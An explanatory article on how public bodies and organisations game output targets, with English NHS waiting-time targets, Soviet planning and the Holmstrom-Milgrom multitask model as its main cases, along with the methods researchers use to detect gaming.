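# Gaming of countable outputs by officials and organisations under public accountability

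## Why organisations held to account favour what can be counted

Public bodies and regulated companies answer to people who see little of their work. Ministers, voters, regulators and investors judge them mostly by figures such as patients seen, pupils passing a test, inspections made and injuries per million hours worked. Organisations often, but not always, respond in ways that improve the figure more than the performance it is meant to measure.

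In 2000 the government set a target for every patient in England to be able to see a general practitioner (GP) within 48 hours by 2004. Practices that met it earned an annual bonus averaging £3,875, according to Ward, in *The patient will see you now*. Some met it by refusing advance bookings, so that no patient in the diary was waiting longer than two days. Diana Church raised this with the prime minister, Tony Blair, in a televised question session during the 2005 election campaign, and left him apparently at a loss (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). She later explained that her doctor had asked to see her son again in a week, but the practice would not book the visit, so she had to ring the day before. *Complaints over GP appointments still await a cure* (Moss, 2005) reports her account alongside a survey of almost 117,000 patients by the Healthcare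 Commission, then the regulator of the health service in England. In the survey, 30% of patients said they could not book three or more working days ahead.

This could happen without anyone lying, because a practice that keeps more appointments free for today has fewer left for next week, as Hamish Meldrum, who chaired the British Medical Association's GPs' committee, pointed out. Ministers had seen the danger. In Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, the health minister John Hutton says that patients should also be able to book further ahead, and that local health trusts must check that practices let them. Such checks evidently had limited effect where a bonus encouraged practices to do otherwise. Still, the government interpreted the 2005 survey as showing that about 70% of patients had both quick and flexible access, so the target did not make every practice respond in the same way.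 A later scheme also rewarded advance booking, as *Patient experience of access to primary care* describes, yet 22% of patients in a 2008 survey still could not book three days ahead, according to 4NI's *NHS 'Failing' On Prompt Access To GP's, Report Says* (2008). The government eventually dropped the 48-hour target as too inflexible, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2014).

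### Outputs, outcomes and two kinds of gaming

An *output* is something an organisation produces that outsiders can count, such as appointments within 48 hours. An *outcome* is the result the public wants from that output, such as better health, more learning or fewer deaths. Outputs can improve while outcomes do not, even when everyone acts in good faith. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) gives the example of labour exchanges, which are meant to help the people who most need help finding work. Governments judge them by the number of people they place. The easiest way to place many people is to take on those who would have found a job anyway, and some Belgian welfare services did learn to skip difficult clients.

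*Uncounted quality* is the part of performance that matters to the outcome but is not in any published measure. For the GPs, it included the ability to book a check-up for next week. It may also have included seeing the same doctor each time, though the evidence is mixed. *Access or continuity*, a 2025 systematic review, contrasts two studies. One compared three practices and found that restrictions on advance booking made it harder for patients to see the doctor of their choice. In the other, researchers posed as patients and telephoned 48 practices, half of them working under the 48-hour policy, and found no difference.

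*Gaming* means raising the measured figure in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the purpose of the measure. It takes two main forms. In *effort diversion*, people move real work from uncounted quality to the counted output, and every number they report is true. In *misreporting*, they change the record rather than the work, by reclassifying, correcting or inventing data. The distinction matters in practice because better auditing can catch misreporting but not effort diversion. Church's practice was diverting effort. It really did see people within two days, so an auditor would have found nothing wrong with its appointment book.

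It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the work has changed or only the record of it. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Supporting people with frailty outside hospitals* (2026), a transcript of MPs questioning health officials, the chair quotes a finding from the national auditors. The share of residents with an agreed or reviewed personal care plan fell from 76% in 2022–23 to 44% in 2024–25, when payments for this work stopped. The auditors cautioned that GPs might still be doing the work without recording it, so the drop could reflect neglect, lapsed paperwork or both.

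### From Ridgway to Goodhart

Doubts about measuring public services with numbers predate most of the targets. In 1938, Clarence Ridley, who ran the American city managers' association, and his assistant Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating police, fire, health, library and other city services. According to *Holding accountability to account*, they judged quantitative measures mostly unsuitable because most services have several purposes, someone has to decide how much each is worth, and nobody could separate a city's effort and competence from the conditions its agencies worked under.

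V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is the classic statement of the problem. Ridgway called numbers useful tools with side effects and warned that the "cure is sometimes worse than the disease", a line quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*. In one of his cases, managers at a public employment office rated interviewers by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers held many interviews but spent too little time finding jobs for the people they interviewed. Counting placements instead leads labour exchanges to prefer clients who are easy to place. According to a summary of the paper by James R. Martin, an emeritus professor, Ridgway found harmful effects from single measures, sets of measures and composite scores, so adding measures was not a sure solution.

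Two later formulations became known as laws. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it monitors. The economist Charles Goodhart, drawing on monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control, because people change their conduct when they know what their data will be used for. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites Goodhart's law in connection with Britain's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply. The GP target plausibly caused both the damage to the work that concerned Campbell and the loss of information that concerned Goodhart. A short wait had probably been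 a fair sign of a well-run practice, but after the target it could equally mean that the practice had closed its diary to advance bookings.

An indicator can also become less useful without any gaming. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how a measure stops separating good performers from bad once everyone has become good at the task, or once the worst performers have gone. An indicator can also understate performance. The share of crimes that the Dutch police solved fell during a period in which they arrested more offenders. Offenders were more often committing crimes in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average. Van Thiel and Leeuw use the case to show that a bad figure may result from a flaw in the indicator, and that an organisation judged on it may face sanctions it does not deserve.

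### The Soviet plan

The longest experiment in governing by output targets took place in the Soviet Union, where central planners gave every enterprise a plan to fulfil. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who studied Soviet factories in the 1950s, found that a director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus typically worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Bevan and Hood draw on Berliner and on a 1958 article by the British economist Alec Nove to identify three habits that such a system produces.

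The *ratchet effect* means holding back performance this year because a better result would raise next year's target. Suppose a factory with a plan of 100 units could make 125, and the planners base the next plan on the last result. A director who makes 125 will need to make 125 again next year just to keep the bonus, with no spare capacity to cover a broken machine or a late coal delivery. A director who makes 105 gets the bonus and keeps most of the spare capacity. Nove's well-known version is that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The effect depends on the director expecting to still be in the job next year.

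The *threshold effect* is the clustering of performance just on the passing side of a target. If the target is 100, a factory at 97 has a strong reason to reach it. A factory that could comfortably exceed the target has little reason to, and may let its performance fall back towards it. A pass mark can also put a producer with excellent results and a few failures below one whose results are all mediocre but just good enough. Planners cannot easily reduce both the threshold effect and the ratchet effect, because replacing the common target with individual targets based on past results strengthens the ratchet effect, and returning to a common target strengthens the threshold effect.

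From Stalin's time to Gorbachev's, observers complained that Soviet enterprises neglected quality. The neglect followed from the units in which plans measured output. A plan in tonnes rewarded weight, so a factory gained nothing by saving steel. A plan in roubles of gross output rewarded the use of expensive materials, and a plan in tonne-kilometres rewarded transport enterprises for hauling heavy goods over long distances. When planners changed the unit, enterprises wasted resources in a different way. All of this was effort diversion, because enterprises really used the steel and travelled the kilometres they reported, but there was also a good deal of outright misreporting.

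The Soviet comparison has limits. Planners there set output targets for almost everything and customers had few alternatives, so other influences diluted the pressures less than in a Western public service. Berliner thought there had been heroic periods when large numbers of people gave planners honest information to their own disadvantage, though he considered them exceptional. Motives therefore matter, and they can change. Bevan and Hood suggest a kind of Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, in which honest managers see others prosper by gaming and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

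### What outsiders can observe

Some kinds of work are much easier to count than others. In 1989 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether anyone can observe what their staff do and whether anyone can observe the results. He called the day-to-day activities "outputs", but that word has a different meaning above, so the table says "activities". The examples are his, as given in *Does Performance Monitoring Work?* (Burgess, Propper and Wilson, 2002).

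| | Outsiders can observe the outcome | Outsiders cannot observe the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can observe the activities** | Production agency: the post, tax collection | Procedural agency: an army in peacetime, health care |
| **Outsiders cannot observe the activities** | Craft agency: an army at war | Coping agency: much police work |

Targets are safest in production agencies, where what is counted is close to the result wanted, but even there a narrow count distorts the work if the agency has several jobs. Overseers of procedural agencies are tempted to count what staff do, because that is all they can see, and the staff then attend to procedure. Craft agencies can answer for their results, so their overseers are left to worry about methods. In coping agencies, the hardest case, overseers measure whatever is easiest to measure, and employees can arrange their work to suit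 the measure without making the public any better off. In Wilson's view, sensible managers of coping agencies concentrate on recruitment, a decent working atmosphere and the handling of complaints.

Burgess and colleagues, drawing on the economist Avinash Dixit, note that public agencies also answer to several groups at once (users, taxpayers, politicians at different levels, professional bodies) that want different things. A strong reward for meeting one group's demands discourages work on the rest. Even without a formal target, politicians have reason to favour visible results, because voters can credit them only for protection they notice.

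### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned these observations into economic theory. Economists had usually modelled a worker (the "agent") with one task and an employer (the "principal") who decides how strongly to reward a noisy measure of the result. Their model gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their leading example was the American dispute over paying teachers by test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

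A stripped-down version needs only school algebra. An agent chooses an amount of counted work, x, and an amount of uncounted quality, q. The principal pays a reward b for each unit of x. "Pays" can stand for any kind of pressure: a bonus, a league table, the threat of dismissal. The agent also cares about doing the job properly, and gets satisfaction m from each unit of either. The cost of the effort is

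½(x² + q²) + γxq.

The squared terms make each extra unit of a task harder than the last. The number γ (gamma) lies between −1 and 1. Work on either task, x or q, makes the other harder if γ is positive, as when both draw on the same hours, and easier if γ is negative.

One more unit of x brings the agent b + m and costs x + γq. One more unit of q brings m and costs q + γx. The agent keeps adding to each task until gain and cost are equal:

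x + γq = b + m

q + γx = m

Replacing q in the upper equation by m − γx, and then working back to q, gives

x = (b + m(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ²)

q = (m(1 − γ) − γb) / (1 − γ²)

The formulas show effort diversion, since a higher reward b raises x and, when the tasks compete, lowers q. The table gives the results for m = 1 and γ = 0.5. Its last three columns show the total value of the work to the public, x + kq, where k is the value of a unit of q in units of x.

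| Reward b | Counted work x | Uncounted quality q | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 2 | Value if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With no reward, the agent divides effort evenly between counted work (x) and uncounted quality (q). At b = 1, x has tripled and q has fallen to zero. The agent is working harder, since x and q together have risen from 1.33 to 2. People who see only the figures for x would consider this a great success.

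Whether the pressure does more harm than good depends on k, the value of a unit of uncounted work relative to a unit of counted work. Each extra unit of reward adds 1/(1 − γ²) to x and takes γ/(1 − γ²) from q, so total value changes by (1 − kγ)/(1 − γ²). Total value falls only when k is above 1/γ, which here is 2. If a unit of uncounted work is worth less than two units of counted work, the pressure does more good than harm, leaving aside the burden of the effort, even though it ruins q. Evidence that a target diverted effort is therefore not enough to show that the target was a mistake. That also requires a judgement about what the lost quality was worth, which will differ between a patient with chest pain and one who wants a routine check-up.

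The rule holds as long as q is above zero. Past b = 1, the agent only produces more x, and a principal who ignored the cost of effort could keep raising the reward until the volume of x made up for the missing quality. With b = 2, x is 3 and the value is 3, above the 2.67 that an agent with no reward delivers when k = 3. But the agent's cost of effort rises from 0.67 to 4.5, far more than the 0.33 gain in value.

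When γ is negative, pressure on the counted task raises the uncounted one as well. At γ = −0.5, raising b from 0 to 1 takes x from 2 to 3.33 and q from 2 to 2.67. For example, a teacher may find it easier to teach pupils to argue if they already read fluently. Much of the dispute about targets is about the sign of γ, which is probably positive in a service already working at full capacity. Amanda Doyle, a director of NHS England, which runs the English health service, told the Public Accounts Committee in February 2026 that where demand exceeds capacity, "pushing to improve one aspect of care inevitably causes consequences to appear elsewhere". Here the push was again for quicker access to GPs, and care for frail older people suffered. MPs later reported that GPs had assessed only 17% of over-65s for frailty in 2024/25. But "inevitably" is too strong, since nine of the 106 local areas in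 Pulse Today's *NHS England ‘hyper-focus’ on access has cut GP capacity to manage frailty* had assessed 90% or more of their older patients, while 32 had assessed under 10%.

Without the satisfaction m, an agent whose tasks compete would supply no q, since nobody pays for it. The social policy scholar Julian Le Grand has argued that strong financial rewards can turn "knights", who serve the public for its own sake, into "knaves". In the model, this means that the reward b lowers m. If a reward of 0.5 lowers m from 1 to 0.75, the public gets less of both tasks than if m had stayed at 1, with x at 1.17 instead of 1.33 and q at 0.17 instead of 0.33.

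To include misreporting, let the agent add z false units to the record and lose ½cz² to the trouble and the risk of exposure. The false units earn bz, so the agent chooses z = b/c. With b = 1 and c = 2, the agent produces 2 units and reports 2.5. Pressure therefore increases both kinds of gaming, but audits and penalties, which raise c, reduce only misreporting and do not raise q. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for manipulation of the measure and observe that the best reward then balances the waste it causes against the genuine work it induces.

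### Why the best reward may be weak, or none

The principal cannot pay for q directly. If the tasks help each other, a larger reward for x brings more q along with it. If they compete, the only way to get more q through pay is to make x less attractive. With the cost function above, and counting the agent's effort as a cost, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

b = (1 − kγ) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)),

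where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² the amount of noise in the measure. Noise makes the best reward smaller, as it does in the older one-task theory. The numerator is the new part. With γ = 0.5 and a perfectly accurate measure, the best reward is 0.5 when k = 1, zero when k = 2 and negative when k = 3. A negative reward would mean fining people for visible output. Agents who can hold back output at no cost to themselves would just do so, and then the sensible choice is no reward at all.

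Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy, care or good advice, and a job done with no care is worth nothing, however fast. The builder does not mind working up to a certain point, or how that time is divided. On a fixed fee, the builder will follow the owner's wishes, but if the owner offers any bonus for speed, all of the builder's attention goes to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of measured performance, the best one has no bonus, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. This depends on two strong assumptions: effort moves freely between the tasks, and the unmeasured task is indispensable. Weakening either assumption usually makes some bonus worthwhile again.

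Holmstrom and Milgrom offer the model as an explanation of why real contracts contain so few incentives, and some evidence supports it. Commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, commonly reward punctuality. Fast-food chains in most cases pay the managers of their own restaurants no explicit incentive, while franchisees, who run near-identical restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Franchisees also own the long-run value of the business, so they have a reason to look after what sales figures don't measure. The evidence is not conclusive, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that home owners may instead leave out punctuality clauses because they keep changing their minds about the design.

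The paper also describes remedies other than weak rewards. The principal can inspect quality alongside quantity, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or restrict competing activities. The principal can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Splitting the job works only when the tasks can be separated. A school might hire different teachers for basic skills and for higher-order thinking, but a GP cannot easily hand over the parts of a consultation that are hard to measure.

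### How researchers detect gaming

When an organisation reports that it has met its target, all may be well. But it may also have neglected unmeasured work, met the target without achieving its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact. Bevan and Hood stress that outsiders see the same reported figure in all four cases, and their evidence on hospitals suggests that each of the three bad cases occurs.

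Researchers disagree about how common gaming is. Lowe and Wilson (2017), in *Playing the Game of Outcomes-based Performance Management*, contrast researchers who interview managers and front-line staff, and hear about gaming almost everywhere, with those who analyse performance data statistically, and have sometimes found none. Two of the latter, Steven Kelman and John Friedman, attributed its absence partly to tasks that help each other, the case of a negative γ. But a statistical test can find only the kind of gaming it is designed to detect. George Boyne and Alex Chen, who studied exam targets for English local authorities, found no sign that schools had kept weak pupils out of exams, but added that schools might still have concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark, which they had not tested.

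One such pattern is *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the passing side of a cut-off. If nobody were responding to the cut-off, the number of cases should change smoothly across it. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the values on either side, then count how many extra cases there are just on the passing side and how many are missing just on the failing side. Bunching is good evidence that people respond to the target but poor evidence of how they respond, because a Soviet factory that worked through the last night of the month and one that invented its last two per cent would both report 100 per cent of the target.

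An *independent check* is a second measure of the same thing, one that the judged organisation does not control or get rewarded for. Burgess and colleagues recommended judging the police by the British Crime Survey, which asks households about crimes they have suffered, because no police force can alter the answers. Patient surveys provided such a check on the GP target. Practices' own returns implied that 99.98% of patients saw a doctor within 48 hours, but in the 2005 survey 12% of patients said they had been unable to. Three years later the Healthcare Commission began to count patients' answers in its official ratings. The share of primary care trusts (the local bodies responsible for GP services) that met the target fell from a stated 80% to 31%, according to Digital Health's *Health check highlights record keeping issues* (2008).

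A gap like that does not prove misreporting. The health secretary, Alan Johnson, objected that another patient survey had put the figure at 87%. The Commission's head of assessment said he did not know what explained the difference. One practice manager quoted in Management in Practice (2008) thought that patients who could not get their usual doctor answered "no" even when another doctor was free, which was enough to meet the target. A second count of the same output also cannot detect effort diversion, which requires measuring the uncounted quality itself. In the 2005 survey, a separate question about booking three days ahead revealed the closed diaries.

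## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

The 48-hour target for GPs was part of a much larger system. In 2001 the Department of Health began to give hospitals in England, and later other parts of the National Health Service (NHS), an annual rating from zero to three stars. By the mid-2000s the ratings covered about 600 organisations of five types, including the trusts that ran hospitals, ambulance services and local primary care. Each rating combined about 50 measures into one score and gave extra weight to a few "key targets", several of them for waiting times.

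Managers of a trust with a poor rating risked dismissal, and the government published the ratings to embarrass trusts that failed. Trusts with good ratings could expect lighter supervision. Bevan and Hood call the regime "targets and terror". The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services but neither published ratings to shame hospitals nor tied direct rewards and sanctions to performance, so researchers could compare England with them.

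### What improved

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40%. The target became a key part of their star rating in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the new consequences for managers probably explain much of the improvement.

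Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. Between April and June 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were attending. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Waits for planned hospital treatment fell too. By the end of March 2003, hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

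Such comparisons leave open the possibility that English waits would have fallen anyway. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) addressed this in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* by subtracting the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones, which removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally. The method assumes that waits in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the targets. According to a summary by the Office of Health Economics (2016), the policy cut the share of English patients waiting more than six months by six or seven percentage points. The size of the estimated effect varied between data sources, but all of them showed a reduction. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales, where hospitals had similar policies and resources to England's until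 2001, and also found that English waits fell by more.

Propper and colleagues report in the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* that shorter waits also fell, whereas a threshold effect would have lengthened waits comfortably under the limit. In a second paper, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), they looked for damage to other aspects of care and found none in death rates or readmissions. Those are fairly crude measures of quality, and a hospital could neglect a good deal without affecting either.

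### How trusts gamed the targets

Nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, even though trusts supplied much of the data used to judge them. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suggest that ministers had little desire for an audit, since it might have undermined the good news. Evidence of gaming therefore emerged haphazardly, through inspections, inquiries and anecdote.

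The number of ambulance calls should fall smoothly as response times lengthen, but in some trusts it jumped at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that someone had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts also had discretion over which calls counted. Some logged fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%. The rules were also ambiguous about when timing began.

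There were strong allegations that ambulance trusts had gamed the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes. This would have improved a trust's overall figure but made rural patients wait longer. The classification rules also meant that some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that fell in the top category.

Doctors in emergency departments reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, because waiting time was counted only from when patients entered the hospital. This left fewer ambulances for other people who needed them, and Bevan and Hood cite a press report that blamed a two-hour ambulance delay for the death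 of a teenage boy. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of deciding to admit them. Inspectors found that some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

A national survey of patients provided an independent check on the four-hour figures. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Two years earlier 69% had said so, while 139 of 158 hospital trusts reported 90%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and many hospitals were using old recording systems not designed for the target. But the eight-point rise in the patients' reports suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

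The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists for planned treatment, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed a mistaken procedure, but in others the manipulation appeared to be deliberate. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which then audited NHS spending, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

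The worst documented harm occurred without any false figures, when a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

These cases include all three bad situations that, as Bevan and Hood point out, look the same as real success in the reported figures. The table lists them alongside a hypothetical success.

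| What lies behind the met target | Example | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance is good throughout | Hypothetical: a hospital treats emergency patients faster and neglects nothing else | Patient surveys, together with checks on other care |
| Unmeasured work has suffered | Eye clinic cancels follow-up appointments | Incident forms filled in by staff |
| The target is met but its purpose is not | Hospital keeps patients in ambulances until it can meet the four-hour limit | Inspectors visiting in person |
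| The target was missed and the record altered | Ambulance trust "corrects" its response times | A spike in the distribution of times |

Clinical services could be scandalously poor in a hospital with three stars or excellent in one with none. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood could not accurately estimate how many organisations were gaming, because the government made so few checks for it. The studies they drew on found gaming in 7% to 33% of the trusts examined, which suggested to them that a significant minority were doing it. They concluded that reported performance had improved dramatically, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

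They wanted to keep targets because the alternatives had failed before. They proposed regular audits of the data, more visits in person and some uncertainty about what the government would measure and when, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Visits would help because staff often tip off inspectors about problems that no statistic covers.

### What the four-hour target did to death rates

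The four-hour target outlived the star ratings. It came into force throughout England in 2004 and applied to 98% of patients until November 2010, when the level was lowered to 95%. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% level in any week was fined for every patient who had stayed more than four hours. Each fine was more than twice the average payment for treating an emergency patient. Departments installed software that tracked how long each patient had been there, and many employed someone to monitor the times. One medical student complained that staff knew patients by how long they had been there rather than by their names or conditions.

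To find out whether this harmed patients, researchers would ideally compare departments with and without the target, but no English department was exempt and nobody had collected systematic waiting times beforehand. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, made use of the bunching itself. They explain their method in detail in a 2019 draft of the paper, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. It has four steps:

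1. Sort the visits into ten-minute bands by total time in the department. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark, according to the IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three economists worked.
2. Mark off the range of times that the target could have affected. Gruber and colleagues started it at 180 minutes, where the pattern begins to change sharply. They ended it at 400 minutes, the point at which the surplus of patients before four hours equals the shortage after it.
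3. Fit a smooth curve to the bands outside this range and continue it across the gap. The curve estimates how long patients would have stayed if nothing had depended on the four-hour mark.
4. Compare the curve with the actual times. Patients within the range spent 21 minutes less in the department on average, a cut of 8%. Those whom hospitals moved from after the mark to before it saved 59 minutes on average.

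Measuring the effect on deaths is harder, because the patients who leave just before four hours are now a mixture. Some would have left then anyway. Others would have stayed longer, and they may be more seriously ill, so the death rate just before the mark could rise even if the target had no effect on anyone's health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the change in the mixture alone:

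expected rate = p × (rate for patients who would have left by then anyway) + (1 − p) × (rate for patients moved forward)

Here p is the share of patients who would have left by then anyway, estimated by comparing the two curves. The death rates come from fitting another smooth curve to the death rate at each length of stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.7 and that without the target the death rate would be 2% for these patients and 4% for the rest. The expected death rate for the whole group is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%. If only 2.2% of the group die, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

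The real figures were similar. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. After a year the relative fall was only 3.1%, mainly because many more of the patients had died by then for other reasons. The IFS puts the absolute fall after a year at 0.3 points, from 9% to 8.7%, so most of the gain lasted. It estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

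The calculation assumes that hospitals did not hand-pick the patients they moved forward. If they had picked the healthiest, the target would seem to save lives when it had only reshuffled patients. Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying the method to things that no target can change, such as a patient's age, where it should show no effect. They found none for age or for arrival by ambulance, but the patients moved forward were slightly more likely to be women and had somewhat worse medical histories. Choosing sicker patients would make the estimate of lives saved too low. Hospitals also had little room to choose, since a typical department had only three or four patients nearing the limit in any hour.

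The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected these patients to keep others within the limit, the comparison would be wrong. New arrivals whom the researchers expected to stay longer than three hours waited longer when several patients ahead of them were close to the limit, but those with shorter expected stays showed no such increase.

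Altered records do not seem to explain the results. Genuine times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and departures from that pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Many hospitals also narrowly missed the target and paid fines that they could have avoided by altering a few more records.

### Shorter waits or extra admissions?

Doctors appear to have gamed the target by admitting 12% more patients than they otherwise would have, because admission ends the measured wait. These patients received no significant extra treatment on the wards, and Gruber and colleagues describe such admissions as placeholders. The admissions still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

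Gruber and colleagues tested whether the target saved lives by shortening stays or by increasing admissions, which kept under observation people whom doctors would otherwise have sent home. They found that the number of lives saved rose and fell with the time saved, not with the number of admissions. They first compared 36 diagnoses. For the more serious ones, the target shortened stays by more but did not increase admissions by more, and death rates fell furthest. They then compared days when the wards were full with days when they had space. On crowded days the target led to fewer extra admissions, but it shortened stays by about as much as usual and prevented about as many deaths.

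The causes of death fit this explanation. Death rates fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and other vascular problems, for whom fast treatment matters. Cancer deaths, which an hour's delay in an emergency department should hardly affect, did not change significantly. Gruber and colleagues call the evidence "highly suggestive" rather than proof, because patients with different diagnoses also differ in other ways.

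Doctors may have needed the waiting-time target because they often cannot tell on arrival which patient with a headache is having a stroke. A rule that speeds up care for everyone also speeds it up for patients whom nobody has yet identified as urgent. The IFS therefore urges caution about replacing the target with one limited to severe conditions, which would miss those patients and might encourage hospitals to manipulate diagnoses.

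These findings suggest that a target can be gamed and still benefit patients. The spike at four hours and the placeholder admissions are typical signs of gaming, yet they accompanied a large fall in deaths at a cost that the NHS would normally accept for a new treatment. Speed is a large part of good care for patients with sepsis, so efforts to meet the target also helped these patients. For the eye patients, however, the appointments that the target did not count were worth far more than a shorter wait for new patients. Researchers judging a target therefore need to measure what happened to patients, including those it did not cover.

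The study does this only in part. Its records begin when a patient enters the department, so they miss any harm to people held in ambulances outside or to patients whose operations were cancelled. It estimates the short-run effect of the penalty at four hours, given the staff and software that departments already had, so it cannot show what would have happened if England had never had the target. It also covers years in which most hospitals were meeting the standard, whereas by December 2019 only 79.8% of patients in England were leaving within four hours.

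The benefit also depends on counting all the time patients spend in the emergency department. Wales has the same four-hour standard, but until recently its hospitals could stop the clock when active treatment ended, even if the patient stayed for observation or to wait for transport. The Welsh government has now abolished these exceptions. In October 2026, 61.1% of patients overall left within four hours, and 47.1% in major departments, according to Nation.Cymru's *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row*.

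### Paying hospitals to check their waiting lists

The standard for planned treatment in England is that 92% of patients on the list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. Hospitals have not met it since 2016. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to meet it again by the end of the parliament, with an interim target of 65% by March 2026. Ministers also point to the total length of the list, which peaked at 7.77 million in September 2023. The list counts "pathways", each running from a referral to the start of treatment, and one person can be on several.

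Hospitals can shorten a waiting list by treating people or by removing entries that should not be there, which is called *validation*. Staff delete duplicates, ask patients whether they still need an appointment, and have clinicians review doubtful cases. Validation has a legitimate purpose, because some people on any long list have recovered, moved away or paid for private treatment, and hospitals waste time chasing them.

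In April 2025 the government ordered trusts to validate their entire lists and removed a cap on the payments they could earn for it, according to a Guardian report quoted by Patient Safety Learning (2025), a charity. The health minister Karin Smyth (2026) confirmed in *Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament, that the rate was £33 for each "clock stop" above a baseline agreed with the hospital. A clock stop ends a patient's recorded wait, with or without treatment. The payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, according to ministers' answers that the opposition's health spokesman, Stuart Andrew, compiled in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). If all of it was paid at that rate, it covered about 986,000 clock stops.

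Such a payment rewards a removal whether or not the patient still needed care. The official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the GP, and the hospital must write to the patient and the GP. But in the answers that Andrew collected, ministers could not say how many pathways validation had removed or how many patients were later put back on a list, and they had not estimated value for money.

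Researchers have had to work out the scale indirectly, as Watson and Fisher (2025) did in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. They took each month's list, added new referrals and subtracted completed pathways. The result should equal the next month's list, but the published list was always shorter. The missing entries, known as *unreported removals*, averaged 244,578 a month in the two years to March 2025. In May 2025 hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, yet the list fell by almost 30,000.

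Some unreported removals have causes other than validation or gaming. Some patients had received treatment that nobody recorded at the time. Others missed a first appointment or had been referred to a hospital that does not carry out the procedure they needed, as NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) explains. Watson and Fisher could not separate these groups with public data and warned that accusations of gaming would persist until somebody could.

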